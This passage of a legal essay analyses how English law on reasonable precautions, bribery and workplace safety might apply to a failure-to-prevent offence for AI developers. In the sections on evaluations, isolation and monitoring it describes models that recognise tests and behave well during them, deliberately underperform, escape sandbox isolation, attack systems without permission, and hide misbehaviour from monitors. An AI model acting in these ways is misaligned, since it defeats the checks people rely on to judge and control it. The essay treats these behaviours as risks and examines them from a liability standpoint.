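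A mine owner won a similar case five years later. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a roof fell on a worker because of slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect in advance. The House of Lords rejected the claimant's argument that the owner could have propped every roof. Lord Reid pointed out that the danger was very rare, and that props would have been expensive, would have fallen well short of complete protection, and might have given the miners a false sense of security. The owner had to do what seemed necessary on the best assessment anyone could make just before the accident. It was therefore not liable, even though it had no assurance that the roof would hold.

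The clearest judicial discussion of whether safety is absolute is in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Mrs Baker had worked until 1989 in a knitting factory with noise of about 85 or 86 decibels, and she lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code had set the limit at 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal had held that what is safe cannot change with time. On that view, her injury showed that the workplace was unsafe.

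The Supreme Court rejected this by three votes to two. Lord Mance held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, so an average employer could rely on the code until the end of 1989. A critic quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* found this ruling "absurd", because a woman injured by the noise had plainly not been safe.

The two dissenting judges also thought that a workplace could be unsafe even if nobody could have foreseen the danger. But according to the UK Supreme Court's summary, they considered foresight when deciding whether a precaution was reasonably practicable. They would have held the employers liable because the risk to some workers was clear by 1976 and ear protectors were not unduly expensive, not because employers had to guarantee that nobody's hearing would be damaged.

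The law is less clear on how much more weight safety should get than cost. In remarks that did not decide the case, Lord Mance criticised the idea that an employer must show a "substantial disproportion" between cost and risk. He thought the employer need only show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. If courts followed him, a developer could justify leaving out a precaution somewhat more easily than *Edwards* suggests.

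### What a developer can prove with unreliable tests

Employers in these cases often had some idea how large the risk was. In 1982, the knitting company Pretty Polly had a table showing the risk of hearing damage at different noise levels. At 85 decibels, the risk rose from 1 per cent after five years to 10 per cent after 40 years, and at 80 decibels it was zero. With figures like these, an employer can estimate how many workers ear protectors will help.

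Even if a court requires only reasonable precautions, an AI developer has to prove that its precautions were reasonable for the risk. If its evaluations cannot measure the risk, or how far a precaution reduces it, even a careful developer may be unable to prove this.

A model that has passed 10,000 tests could still plausibly fail on up to three in 10,000 tasks. Suppose each failure would do £100,000 of damage and a human check costing £3 per task would catch every failure. At the highest plausible failure rate, the check would prevent £30 of expected damage per task, so a reasonable developer would pay for it. If the true rate were one in ten million, the check would prevent only a penny of expected damage per task and would cost 300 times as much as it saved.

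No one can tell from the test record which of these rates is closer to the truth, so a developer that left out the check could not prove that doing so was reasonable. This seems fair, because it could have paid for the check. The harder case is a developer that has taken every such precaution, still faces a risk of unknown size, and can do nothing more except not run the model.

How much this matters depends on what is wrong with evaluations. They might be uninformative, informative but biased towards safe-looking results, or able to show danger reliably but never its absence. Suppose that ten out of 100 models are dangerous, that safe models always pass the evaluation, and that the developer does not know whether its model is safe or dangerous.

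Current evaluations give some information about whether a model is dangerous, since they have caught models attacking systems that they had no permission to access. If evaluations were uninformative, dangerous models would pass as often as safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models were dangerous and all 100 passed. A model that had passed would still be 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. The developer could not use its test results, and its defence would have to rest on precautions that work even if the model is dangerous.

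If some dangerous models recognise an evaluation and behave well during it, the results will be biased towards safety. Suppose that ten of 100 models are dangerous, and that the evaluation passes every safe model and fails every dangerous model that does not recognise it. If five of the dangerous models recognise it, 95 models pass and about 5 per cent of those are dangerous. If nine do, 99 pass and about 9 per cent of those are dangerous. A developer that does not know how many models recognise the test cannot tell which figure applies, although it knows that a pass is some evidence of safety.

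The developer can still rely on this defence if it can show how it allowed for the bias. For instance, it might have designed its safeguards for a failure rate ten times the highest rate that its test results made plausible. A court should have little sympathy for a developer that took clean results at face value after its own researchers had reported that the model often recognised tests. Comparisons between models need the same caution, since a newer model may look safer only because it recognises more of the tests.

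Passing an evaluation never proves that a model is safe, but it is some evidence of safety if the evaluation usually catches dangerous models. The claim that evaluations reliably show danger but never its absence therefore cannot be quite right. Suppose that ten of 100 models are dangerous, and that an evaluation catches eight of them without flagging any safe models. Only two of the 92 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the original 100.

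This limit weakens the defence least, because the developer can still prove that it looked hard for danger and acted on what it found. A developer has a serious problem if its evaluations found a danger that it then claims to have fixed, since it must show that the fix worked, and tests are much worse at showing that.

The developer has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its precautions were reasonable, not any of these percentages. It does not win merely by showing that its model was 98 per cent likely to be safe, because a 2 per cent chance that a model will disable a hospital's computers may be far too high. A developer that cannot put any probability on the harm may still prove that its precautions were reasonable given how little it knew.

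### Precautions that do not depend on a trustworthy model

A developer can protect people without trusting its model. An agent with no network connection cannot send a customer's records to anyone, whatever its disposition, and an agent with permission only to read a database cannot delete it. Engineers can test such restrictions by trying every way they can think of to get around them, and outside experts can repeat the tests.

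*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends that AI developers follow the model of aviation software, whose makers must document their work throughout the software's life so that the authorities can audit it. A developer that kept similar records of its restrictions would have concrete evidence to show a court.

Restrictions also reduce how much the developer needs to know about the failure rate. In the example above, suppose that limited permissions cut the damage from each failure from £100,000 to £1,000. At the highest plausible failure rate, the expected damage is then 30 pence per task. If the tests understated the failure rate and the true rate is ten times higher, the expected damage is £3. If each task is worth £5 to customers, running the model is worthwhile at either rate, so the developer can defend its decision without knowing which rate is correct.

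A capable model may find a hole in its isolation that the engineers missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, so the strength of the isolation depends on the model's abilities. A developer can usually learn more about a model's abilities than about its disposition, but a model that deliberately underperformed in tests would make its isolation look stronger than it was. A cautious developer would therefore design the isolation for a more capable model than the test results suggest.

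Monitoring depends more on the model's behaviour, especially if the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. A log of opened files and sent messages is more reliable evidence because it records what the model did. Engineers can plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags, although a model that is trying to hide its misbehaviour may be harder to catch. They can also measure how long it takes to shut the model down after an alarm. Shutdown helps with slow or repeated harms, but not with harm that is complete within seconds.

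In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The early tasks are real ones, which avoids much of the mismatch between tests and use. After n tasks without a failure, the 3/n rule gives the highest plausible failure rate. If the next stage is k times as large, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as about:

(3/n) × kn = 3k

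A developer that makes each stage twice as large as the last risks about six failures in the next stage, and one that makes each stage ten times as large risks about 30. The number of tasks completed so far without failure does not change these figures, because a longer record also means a larger next stage. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, that later users resemble earlier ones and that someone notices the failures. Staged release is therefore a sensible precaution against harms that society can tolerate a few times, but a poor one against a harm that must not happen even once, because it finds failures by exposing early users to them.

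Some developers publish their models' internal parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Such a developer cannot monitor the copies, restrict their permissions or shut them down. Because the Ministry of Justice links adequacy to control, the developer might argue that the law should expect less of it. But it chose to give up that control and should have to show that doing so was reasonable.

A developer that knows its tests are unreliable also has a reason to take more care. In *Baker*, Lord Mance relied on an earlier judgment that an employer with above-average knowledge of a risk may have to take above-average precautions. Pretty Polly and another employer, Meridian, understood by 1983 that noise below the official limit could damage some workers' hearing. The Supreme Court held that they should have acted by the start of 1985, five years earlier than average employers had to. Similarly,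 a developer that has found evidence that its model recognises tests could not defend itself by citing official guidance that treated test results as reliable.

The rule might discourage developers from studying evaluation awareness, since the less informed employers gained five extra years free of liability. *Edwards* counters this to some extent, because the Coal Board lost when its officials had not thought about the question. Courts also hold employers to what they ought to have known, but it is hard to prove what a company would have discovered if it had looked.

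### When the only reasonable precaution is not to run the model

The judges in these cases weighed the cost of props and ear protectors, not the cost of closing the mine or the factory. An AI developer's possible precautions include not running the model at all, so the developer must also prove that running it was reasonable given the risk that remained after its other precautions.

On Asquith's scales, the sacrifice is what people would lose if the developer did not run the model. That loss is only the model's advantage over the next best way of doing the work, so it may be smaller than it seems. If an older or more restricted model could do most of the work, holding back the new one would be a small sacrifice.

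The comparison can also support releasing a model. If OpenAI was right that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping customers on the older model might have exposed them to more risk, although OpenAI could have withdrawn both.

Not running the model is the only reasonable precaution if a failure could do damage far out of proportion to the value of the task and the developer cannot limit that damage without relying on the model's good behaviour. Whether these conditions hold often depends on the task. A model can summarise documents without network access, but it can't manage a hospital's computer systems without access that would also let it disable them, and having a person approve every action would remove much of the benefit. A developer might reasonably run the same model for the summaries but not for the hospital. If the developer ran it for the hospital and patients died, the developer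 would have to show that the risk had been low enough, which current evaluations could not do.

Under English law, deciding not to use AI could be negligent. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, addresses AI harms that nobody intended. It concerns compensation rather than criminal liability and is not binding. Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, carries a detailed account of it. The taskforce expects courts to ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. It thinks a professional might be negligent for using an unsuitable model or not checking its output, but also, in some circumstances, for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

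The taskforce notes that an NHS trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. This liability is an exception to the usual approach in negligence, and it leads to compensation rather than a criminal conviction.

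The taskforce is more lenient towards companies that build general-purpose models. It thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A court might hold a developer responsible for creating a "source of danger" if it built a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain harms. But the taskforce expects such cases to be rare, and to require more extreme circumstances the more general-purpose the model is.

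This approach would work badly in a failure-to-prevent offence. A general-purpose model's many uses would help protect its developer, even though they are one reason nobody can test the model thoroughly. Parliament could avoid this by imposing the duty in the statute. The court would then go straight to whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

The developer could still argue that it had not foreseen the harm, but this would be less convincing if its evaluations had revealed the same kind of behaviour. In *Marshall*, Lord Tucker said that a mine owner's duty to make a roof secure covered all known geological hazards of mining, but not earthquakes or atom bombs. Unauthorised attacks on other people's systems are now a known hazard of running capable agents. A developer might be unable to predict when one would happen, but it could not reasonably ignore the possibility when deciding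 whether to run the model.

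## Whether the defence amounts to strict liability in practice

The procedures defence requires only reasonable precautions, but it gives a company little protection if juries hardly ever accept it. Liability is then near-strict, because harm leads to conviction about as reliably as it would if the statute contained no defence.

The defence amounts to strict liability in practice only if companies lose even when they took proper care. A low success rate does not prove this by itself, because the companies that went to trial may all have been careless, in which case they ought to have lost.

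### The Skansen case

In the Bribery Act's first seven years in force, only one company, Skansen Interiors, put the defence to a jury. It refurbished offices and had about 30 staff, who worked in a single open-plan room. Its managing director, Stephen Banks, paid £10,000 to a project manager at a property company and offered him another £29,000, in connection with contracts worth about £6 million.

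In January 2014 the Skansen group brought in a new chief executive, Pigden-Bennett, to turn the business round. He gave his account in MLex's *Skansen was charged with bribery in UK despite self-reporting, former CEO says*. He found evidence of the bribes and dismissed Banks and another manager that March. He told the company that he would resign if it kept quiet, then reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the City of London police. According to Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018), the company reportedly also handed over confidential and legally privileged documents. It stopped trading in May 2014.

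The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) charged it anyway, and Skansen pleaded not guilty. According to the settlement survey *DPA tracker*, Skansen had a general ethics policy, office posters reminding staff of it, and a rule that significant payments needed two signatures. Skansen argued that a firm of its size needed nothing more elaborate. It also pointed out that it had stopped the larger payment before it went out, which suggested that its controls worked.

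The prosecution replied that Skansen had no specific anti-bribery policy, no proper training and nobody in charge of compliance. The jury convicted Skansen in early 2018. The company had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment. Banks and the project manager had pleaded guilty and went to prison for 12 and 20 months respectively, according to Construction Enquirer's *Construction boss and developer jailed for contracts bribery* (2018).

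The outcome is poor evidence that careful companies lose, though it seems harsh on a company whose new management had reported the crime. Skansen lacked measures that the government's guidance had recommended since 2011. The person paying the bribes also ran the company, so posters about ethics were unlikely to stop him. A jury could accept that small firms need only simple procedures and still find Skansen's inadequate.

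The lack of explanation for the Skansen verdict would worry an AI developer more than the verdict itself. Juries do not give reasons, and Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson note in *The Jury is Out on Compliance* that the judge did not say what she thought adequate procedures would have been. Other companies therefore could not learn which missing measure had led to Skansen's conviction.

The CPS also treated Skansen's later adoption of a detailed policy as an admission that its earlier arrangements were deficient. AI developers normally change their safeguards after an incident, and the public would want them to. If prosecutors could treat these changes as admissions, improving safeguards would weaken a developer's defence. American federal courts exclude evidence of later safety measures when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, and a legislature could write a similar rule into an AI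 offence.

### The argument that a failed procedure cannot be adequate

When a House of Lords committee reviewed the Bribery Act in 2018 and 2019, some practitioners told it that procedures could not have been adequate if bribery had occurred. Eoin O'Shea, a lawyer who gave evidence to the committee, objects that this reading treats "adequate" as "perfect". In *The Bribery Act*, O'Shea (2019) finds a trace of the same reasoning in a judgment approving a settlement with Standard Bank. The court remarked that the bank's prevention measures "did not prevent" the suspected bribery. O'Shea doubts that the judge meant this as a ruling on adequacy, because nobody had argued the point in detail.

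The committee rejected the practitioners' reading and concluded that "adequate" means nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances". It recommended that the official guidance explain this. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who had overseen the major bribery settlements, agreed that a court would read the word that way.

The two phrases have caused confusion over which is more demanding. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021) records the Lords' debate on the report, in which Baroness Bowles recalled that during the passage of the Bribery Act people had thought "reasonable in all circumstances" too demanding and had chosen "adequate" as the lower bar. She observed that a peer congratulated on an "adequate speech" might not take it as a compliment. Others later read "adequate" as the more demanding standard, because any procedure looks inadequate after a bribe.

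The government largely agreed with the committee on the law. In the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019), ministers thought it "very unlikely" that a company with reasonable procedures would lose the defence because those procedures had failed once. But they did not commit to amending the guidance, and they refused to list procedures that would probably provide a good defence, saying that businesses vary too much.

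A British judge is therefore unlikely to tell a jury that a failure proves inadequacy. Jurors may still reason that way, particularly if the judge tells them to give the words their "everyday meaning", as the judge in Skansen did.

### Why so few companies contest the charge

Prosecutors have rarely used the Bribery Act. Regulation Tomorrow's *Review of the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2019) reports that the CPS began about 42 proceedings for all offences under the Act between 2014 and mid-2018. Most of the large corporate cases have ended in settlements.

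In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor charges the company but suspends the case while the company pays a penalty and reforms itself. A judge must approve the terms, but by then the company has usually conceded that its procedures were inadequate, so the court does not have to decide whether they were adequate.

Companies have strong reasons to settle. Lord Gold, a member of the Lords committee who has worked with several companies that settled, told the Lords that a conviction can bar a business from government contracts around the world. Settling can also reduce the penalty. The court gave Rolls-Royce a 50 per cent discount for cooperating, even though the company had not reported itself. Since April 2025, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has promised to invite companies to negotiate an agreement if they report themselves and cooperate fully, unless there are exceptional circumstances,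 according to Mondaq's *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026). A company with a reasonable chance of acquittal may still choose to settle, because it would rather make a certain payment than take even a small risk of ruin.

Settlements can also leave the underlying crime unproven. The SFO reached agreements with Tesco and Rolls-Royce but did not successfully prosecute any individual in either case. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) concludes more generally that a company's acceptance of the facts in negotiation differs from a jury's finding after a contested trial.

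The SFO had made no such agreement for five years when it recently settled with the defence supplier Ultra Electronics, which paid a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) suggests that settlements may have become the agency's most reliable way of dealing with major companies, because it struggles when defendants contest a case. The SFO has also accused United Insurance Brokers of failing to prevent the bribery of officials in Ecuador. If that case is contested at trial, a jury may have to consider the defence in a more typical setting than Skansen's.

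No prosecution under the newer fraud offence appears to have reached a verdict. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025, and Mondaq's *One Year On* (2026) describes enforcement in its first year as "limited". Complex fraud takes years to investigate, so the first year gives almost no indication of how juries will treat the defence.

These figures also leave out any company that avoided a charge because of the defence. Suppose bribery comes to light at 100 companies, 30 of which had good procedures. If prosecutors drop those 30 cases and convict the other 70 companies, the conviction rate is 100 per cent even though the defence protected every company it should have. The combined rate of convictions and settlements would also be 100 per cent if prosecutors charged all 100 companies and every one settled or lost, in which case the defence would have protected none of them. The public record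 does not show which scenario is closer to reality. The first is at least possible, because the SFO publishes guidance on how it assesses a company's procedures when deciding what to do with a case.

An AI developer would face similar pressure to settle, especially if it sold models to governments. Its settlement might become the industry's best guide to adequate safety procedures, even though no one had argued in court that the developer's original procedures were adequate.

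### How workplace safety law divides the burden

Workplace safety law has a much longer record of prosecutions than failure-to-prevent offences. *Failing to prevent fraud* (McNeill, 2023) compares the two because both make the organisation prove that its precautions were reasonable. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their workers' safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 40 makes employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more.

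The House of Lords explained how this works in *R v Chargot* (2008). A young worker was driving a dumper truck on a farm in Lancashire when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and its exact cause remained unclear. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify what specifically they had done wrong. The Lords held that the prosecution had only to prove that the work had exposed the man to a material risk, meaning one that was more than trivial or fanciful. His death at work was nearly enough to prove this. The employer then had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

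An AI developer under a reversed burden would be in a similar position. Prosecutors could prove that the model caused the harm without explaining why it did so, and the developer would have to justify its precautions against a failure it might not understand either.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reported convictions in more than nine in ten of its completed prosecutions in recent years. Many defendants plead guilty, and inspectors choose which cases to bring, so this rate is not enough to show that liability is nearly strict. It does not measure how often a careful employer wins when it contests the charge. Employers have some protection because the prosecution must prove there was a real risk. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headteacher's conviction after a three-year-old had jumped from steps at school and later died. The court found that the steps posed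 no risk beyond those of everyday life.

Australian law now places more of the burden of proof on prosecutors. New South Wales once had a law like Britain's, under which a court convicted a farm owner, Graeme Kirk, and his company after their experienced farm manager died driving an all-terrain vehicle off a road and down a steep slope. In *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions, partly because the charges did not identify any measure that Kirk and his company should have taken. Without that, a defendant could only try to prove that it had taken every possible precaution. Under the model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state except Victoria has since adopted in some form, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer failed to do what was reasonably practicable.

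If Parliament followed the same pattern for AI, prosecutors would have to name a precaution that the developer could reasonably have taken and did not. They could probably do this when a developer gave an agent network access that it did not need. It would be much harder when alignment training had allegedly left a bad disposition in place, because they would have to identify better training that was available at the time. Such an offence would not amount to strict liability in practice. It might well be too lenient, because courts would convict developers only of simple security mistakes.

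### What an incident reveals about care

Under either burden, jurors learn that harm occurred before they consider whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski tested its effect on judgments of liability in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. Others read nearly the same information, but learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In the first group, 24 per cent thought the flood likely enough to justify the precaution, whereas 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions intended to reduce the bias did not measurably help.

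The participants were not real jurors, who hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. They are still a reason to expect some juries to convict companies whose decisions would have looked reasonable before the incident. Hindsight would probably be a particular problem in AI trials, because a developer's test records may contain thousands of odd results, and one that resembles the incident will look like a warning afterwards.

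Hindsight bias is an error, but inferring carelessness from a failure can be reasonable. A failure is evidence of carelessness if careless companies fail more often than careful ones, and the more care reduces failures, the stronger that evidence is.

Suppose that half of all firms are careful. If careful firms fail 1 per cent of the time and careless ones 10 per cent, the probability that a firm which has failed was careful is:

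(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

Now suppose that precautions make little difference, so that careful firms fail 1 per cent of the time and careless ones 1.2 per cent. The probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.012) ≈ 45%

In the second case, the failure lowers the probability that the company took precautions only from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. The less precautions change the risk, the less an incident reveals about whether the company took them. How much it reveals depends only on the ratio between the failure rates with and without precautions.

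The proportion of careful firms matters too. Suppose 90 per cent of firms are careful. Even if careful firms fail only 1 per cent of the time and careless firms 10 per cent, about 47 per cent of the firms that fail will have been careful. A jury that assumed every failure came from a careless firm would convict nearly as many careful firms as careless ones.

The same arithmetic shows how strong a careful firm's evidence must be. Suppose half of firms are careful and care cuts the failure rate tenfold. After a failure, the firm can show that it was more probably careful than not only if a careful firm is more than ten times as likely as a careless one to have produced records like its own. If careless firms fail only 1.2 times as often, records that are slightly more typical of careful firms are enough. Courts do not calculate this way, but a sensible juror would reason in the same direction.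 The danger is that jurors will assume a tenfold difference, roughly what they expect of locks, brakes or accounting controls, when the precautions in question have a much smaller effect.

How strongly harm by an AI suggests negligence depends on the precaution in question. Cutting off an agent's network access can greatly reduce the chance that it attacks another company, so an attack by a supposedly isolated agent is fairly strong evidence that someone configured the isolation badly. Nobody knows how much a given round of alignment training reduces the chance of serious misbehaviour in unfamiliar settings. If the reduction is small, a jury can infer little from the model's harmful behaviour about how carefully the developer trained it.

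Large numbers of users weaken the inference further. Suppose that a careful developer's model causes harm in one task in a million, a careless developer's does so in one in 100,000, and each model performs ten million tasks. If failures are independent, the careful developer should expect about ten harmful incidents and the careless one about 100. Both are almost certain to have at least one, so the fact that an incident occurred is almost no evidence that a developer was careless. The number of incidents is much better evidence, but a failure-to-prevent offence lets prosecutors proceed after one, so they could charge either developer.

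A developer should be cautious about relying on this argument in court. To show that the incident is weak evidence of whether it took care, it may have to show that its precautions barely reduced the risk. The prosecution could then ask why the developer ran a model it could do so little to control.

### Effects before any trial

Some people regard the small number of trials as a success. Lord Gold told the House of Lords that, despite few prosecutions, the bribery offence had been "most successful" because it made chief executives and boards review their businesses. Some companies stopped using foreign sales agents, a common source of bribes, and dealt with their customers directly. Mondaq's *The Compliance Conundrum* (2026) finds no major change in enforcement but significant changes in how companies manage bribery risk.

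On this view, the defence is useful years before any trial because it gives companies a reason to build good procedures. Critics conclude from the same record that the defence is illusory, because no company is known to have won with it at trial and large companies give it up in exchange for a settlement. McNeill reports the objection that the similar fraud offence might punish organisations for conduct they could not have prevented, while doing little to reduce fraud.

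The evidence of changed conduct is credible, but much of it comes from people who helped to review the Act or who advise companies on complying with it. Outside measures are not much help. Lord Stunell pointed out that Britain's score on an international corruption index had fallen from 82 to 77 in four years, but the index measures perceptions of public-sector corruption, so it is weak evidence of whether British companies pay bribes abroad.

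Even if companies did change their conduct, that does not prove that the defence would protect them in court, because strict liability would also give them a reason to prevent bribery, to avoid conviction. The defence adds a reason to adopt and document good procedures only if companies believe that prosecutors or juries will count those procedures in their favour. They can believe this even if no company has ever won a trial, as long as prosecutors drop cases or offer better terms when the procedures were good.

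The incentive also depends on what a company can change. An engineering firm that feared prosecution could remove much of the risk by dismissing its foreign agents. An AI developer with the same fear could restrict its model's permissions or keep it out of hospital systems, and the offence would then have done some good without a conviction. But the developer still could not verify the model's disposition. If it expected a jury to convict after any serious incident, it might spend more on safety research, or it might spend the money on records that would look good at trial.

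## Treating best available practice as adequate

A legislature could make these trials more predictable by defining "adequate" in the statute. It could tell courts to acquit any developer that followed best available practice, meaning the most protective precautions any developer could have taken at the time, however much risk remained. If a model disabled a hospital's computers and patients died, its developer would still be acquitted if it proved that nobody could have run the model there more safely.

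### What the developer would have to prove

The safest thing a developer can do is leave the model switched off, so the standard makes sense only if the statute first specifies what the developer is trying to do, such as selling a coding agent to the public. If the statute instead required the safest way of using the model for any purpose, the developer might have to limit it to 20 vetted users and have a person approve every action. Hardly any commercial release would then meet the standard.

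Drafters would also have to define what a developer "could" do. A small company can't pay for a monitoring team the size of OpenAI's, and no company can use a technique that a rival keeps secret. A sensible rule would excuse a developer for not using methods it had no way of learning or buying, but it would not accept lack of money as an excuse, since a company that can't afford the precautions need not run a frontier model.

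Best available practice is a higher standard than industry custom, because developers may all leave out a precaution that costs too much or that nobody has demanded. It is also higher than average practice. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court let average employers rely on the official noise limit until the end of 1989. If the law had required best available practice, every employer would have had to provide ear protectors as soon as any employer could.

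The phrase resembles "best available techniques", on which the European Union bases its permits for large factories and power stations. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, a technique is "available" only if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and advantages. Regulators must also add conditions to a factory's permit if the best techniques would still leave the local air or water below a separate legal quality standard. Best available practice, as defined here, is stricter about cost, because expense would never excuse a missing precaution, and more lenient about results, because the defence would hold however much danger remained.

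### Weighing cost against an unknown risk

Courts that ask whether a precaution was reasonable usually do consider its cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss, the precaution is due when:

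B < P × L

Suppose a model could cause a loss of £200 million, and a £2 million precaution would prevent it. If the probability of the loss is known to be 2 per cent, the expected loss is £4 million. The precaution costs half as much, so a developer that left it out would be negligent.

Now suppose that the developer knows only that the probability lies between 0.01 and 5 per cent. The precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 1 per cent, a threshold that falls within that range.

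| Assumption about the probability | Expected loss | Is the £2 million precaution due? |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.01% | £20,000 | No |
| It could be anywhere in the range, with every value equally likely | About £5 million | Yes |
| It is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, and so on up the range | About £1.6 million | No |
| It is 5% | £10 million | Yes |

The two middle rows use the same range but give opposite answers because they distribute the uncertainty across it differently. The evidence does not favour either distribution, so the verdict would depend on who had the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove the probability was below 1 per cent would lose, and so would a prosecutor who had to prove it was above 1 per cent.

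A court applying the standard of best available practice does not need to know the probability of harm. The developer must take an available £2 million precaution even if the expected loss is only £20,000. In this respect the standard is harsher than Learned Hand's test, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

Best available practice is much more lenient about the decision to run the model. Suppose that the range of 0.01 to 5 per cent describes the risk remaining after every possible precaution, and that £2 million is what customers would lose if the developer held the model back. The figures in the table are unchanged, so Hand's formula still gives no clear answer. A court applying best available practice would clear the developer at either end of the range, and also at a risk of 50 per cent.

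### Arguments for the standard

Since this standard does not depend on the probability, a developer can find out before an incident whether it has a defence. It can compare its precautions with what others have published and fill the gaps. Prosecutors can make the same comparison afterwards. The standard also rises as researchers find better methods, so Parliament would not need to amend the statute each time.

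The defence also gives developers a reason to take precautions that the threat of conviction alone might not justify. Suppose that a conviction would cost a developer £100 million, and that its last missing precaution costs £2 million and cuts the chance of an incident from 5 to 4 per cent. If the developer expects a jury to convict it after any incident, the precaution reduces the expected cost of conviction by only £1 million. If the precaution completes its defence, it removes the whole expected cost of £5 million, which is more than the precaution costs. This works only for a developer close to full compliance, because one that knows it will miss another required precaution gains nothing in court from this one.

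Supporters can also argue that it is unfair to punish a company for failing to do the impossible. That is a good reason not to blame a developer for lacking a training method that nobody has invented, but it does not excuse running the model without one.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, illustrates the difference. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their crews may have been able to do little once the gale struck, but their owner was still liable for sending them out without working radios. Radios would have helped only by letting the masters know when to stop.

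Evaluations of AI models likewise protect people only if the developer is willing to change or hold back a model that does badly. A statute could reasonably make acting on bad results part of best available practice. That would cover developers that ignore warnings, but a developer whose poor tests produced no warning would still have its defence.

### When a whole industry falls behind

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner could plausibly say that it had done what most of the industry did, since only one line supplied its boats with radios as a matter of course. Hand did not treat industry practice as decisive, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A standard of best available practice would also have required radios, since suitable ones were on sale. The objection that a whole industry can be careless together therefore fails against that standard when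 the industry has merely been slow to adopt something that exists.

The objection is much stronger when the industry has been slow to invent safer methods. If nobody had developed a suitable radio, a court applying best available practice would have cleared every tug owner, however many barges sank. The standard can also treat a safer developer worse than a more dangerous one. It would clear a developer whose model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if no better methods exist, but fault one whose model has a 0.01 per cent chance if that developer left out a precaution that would have reduced the chance to 0.009 per cent.

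Developers also have little legal reason to improve poor methods. A company that follows best available practice does not reduce its risk of conviction by funding research into a better monitor. If the research succeeds, the company and its rivals must pay to run the new monitor or lose their defence. Some companies would still fund the work to protect their customers or reputation, and AISI or university researchers could raise the standard without the developers' help. But the companies with the best access to frontier models would have the least legal incentive to find better methods.

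Competition adds to the problem. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the start of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that started at once could still say that it had used the best methods available that day. If it waited for better ones, it would lose part of its lead, and its decision to start training would be no easier to defend.

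Even when good methods exist, experts may disagree about which are best. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient fractured both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant, which would have made fractures less likely but carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the jury found for the hospital.

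Best available practice is stricter in principle, because a developer couldn't choose the less protective of two accepted methods. But doctors in *Bolam* could reasonably disagree about which method protected the patient better, and AI developers face similar choices. Outside evaluators with deep access to a model can test it more thoroughly, but the model could then leak through more people. A court might have to accept either choice if responsible experts supported it, and many of those experts work for AI companies or hope to.

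The House of Lords limited this deference in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered brain damage. She said she would not have put a breathing tube into him even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts must weigh the risks against the benefits. They found the opinion supporting the doctor defensible, so the claim failed.

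Applied to AI, *Bolitho* is in one way more demanding than best available practice, because experts defending a release would have to show that they had weighed the remaining risk against the benefit. Listing the developer's precautions would not be enough. As with Hand's formula, the comparison would be difficult because the probability of harm is unknown.

### How much developers' practices differ

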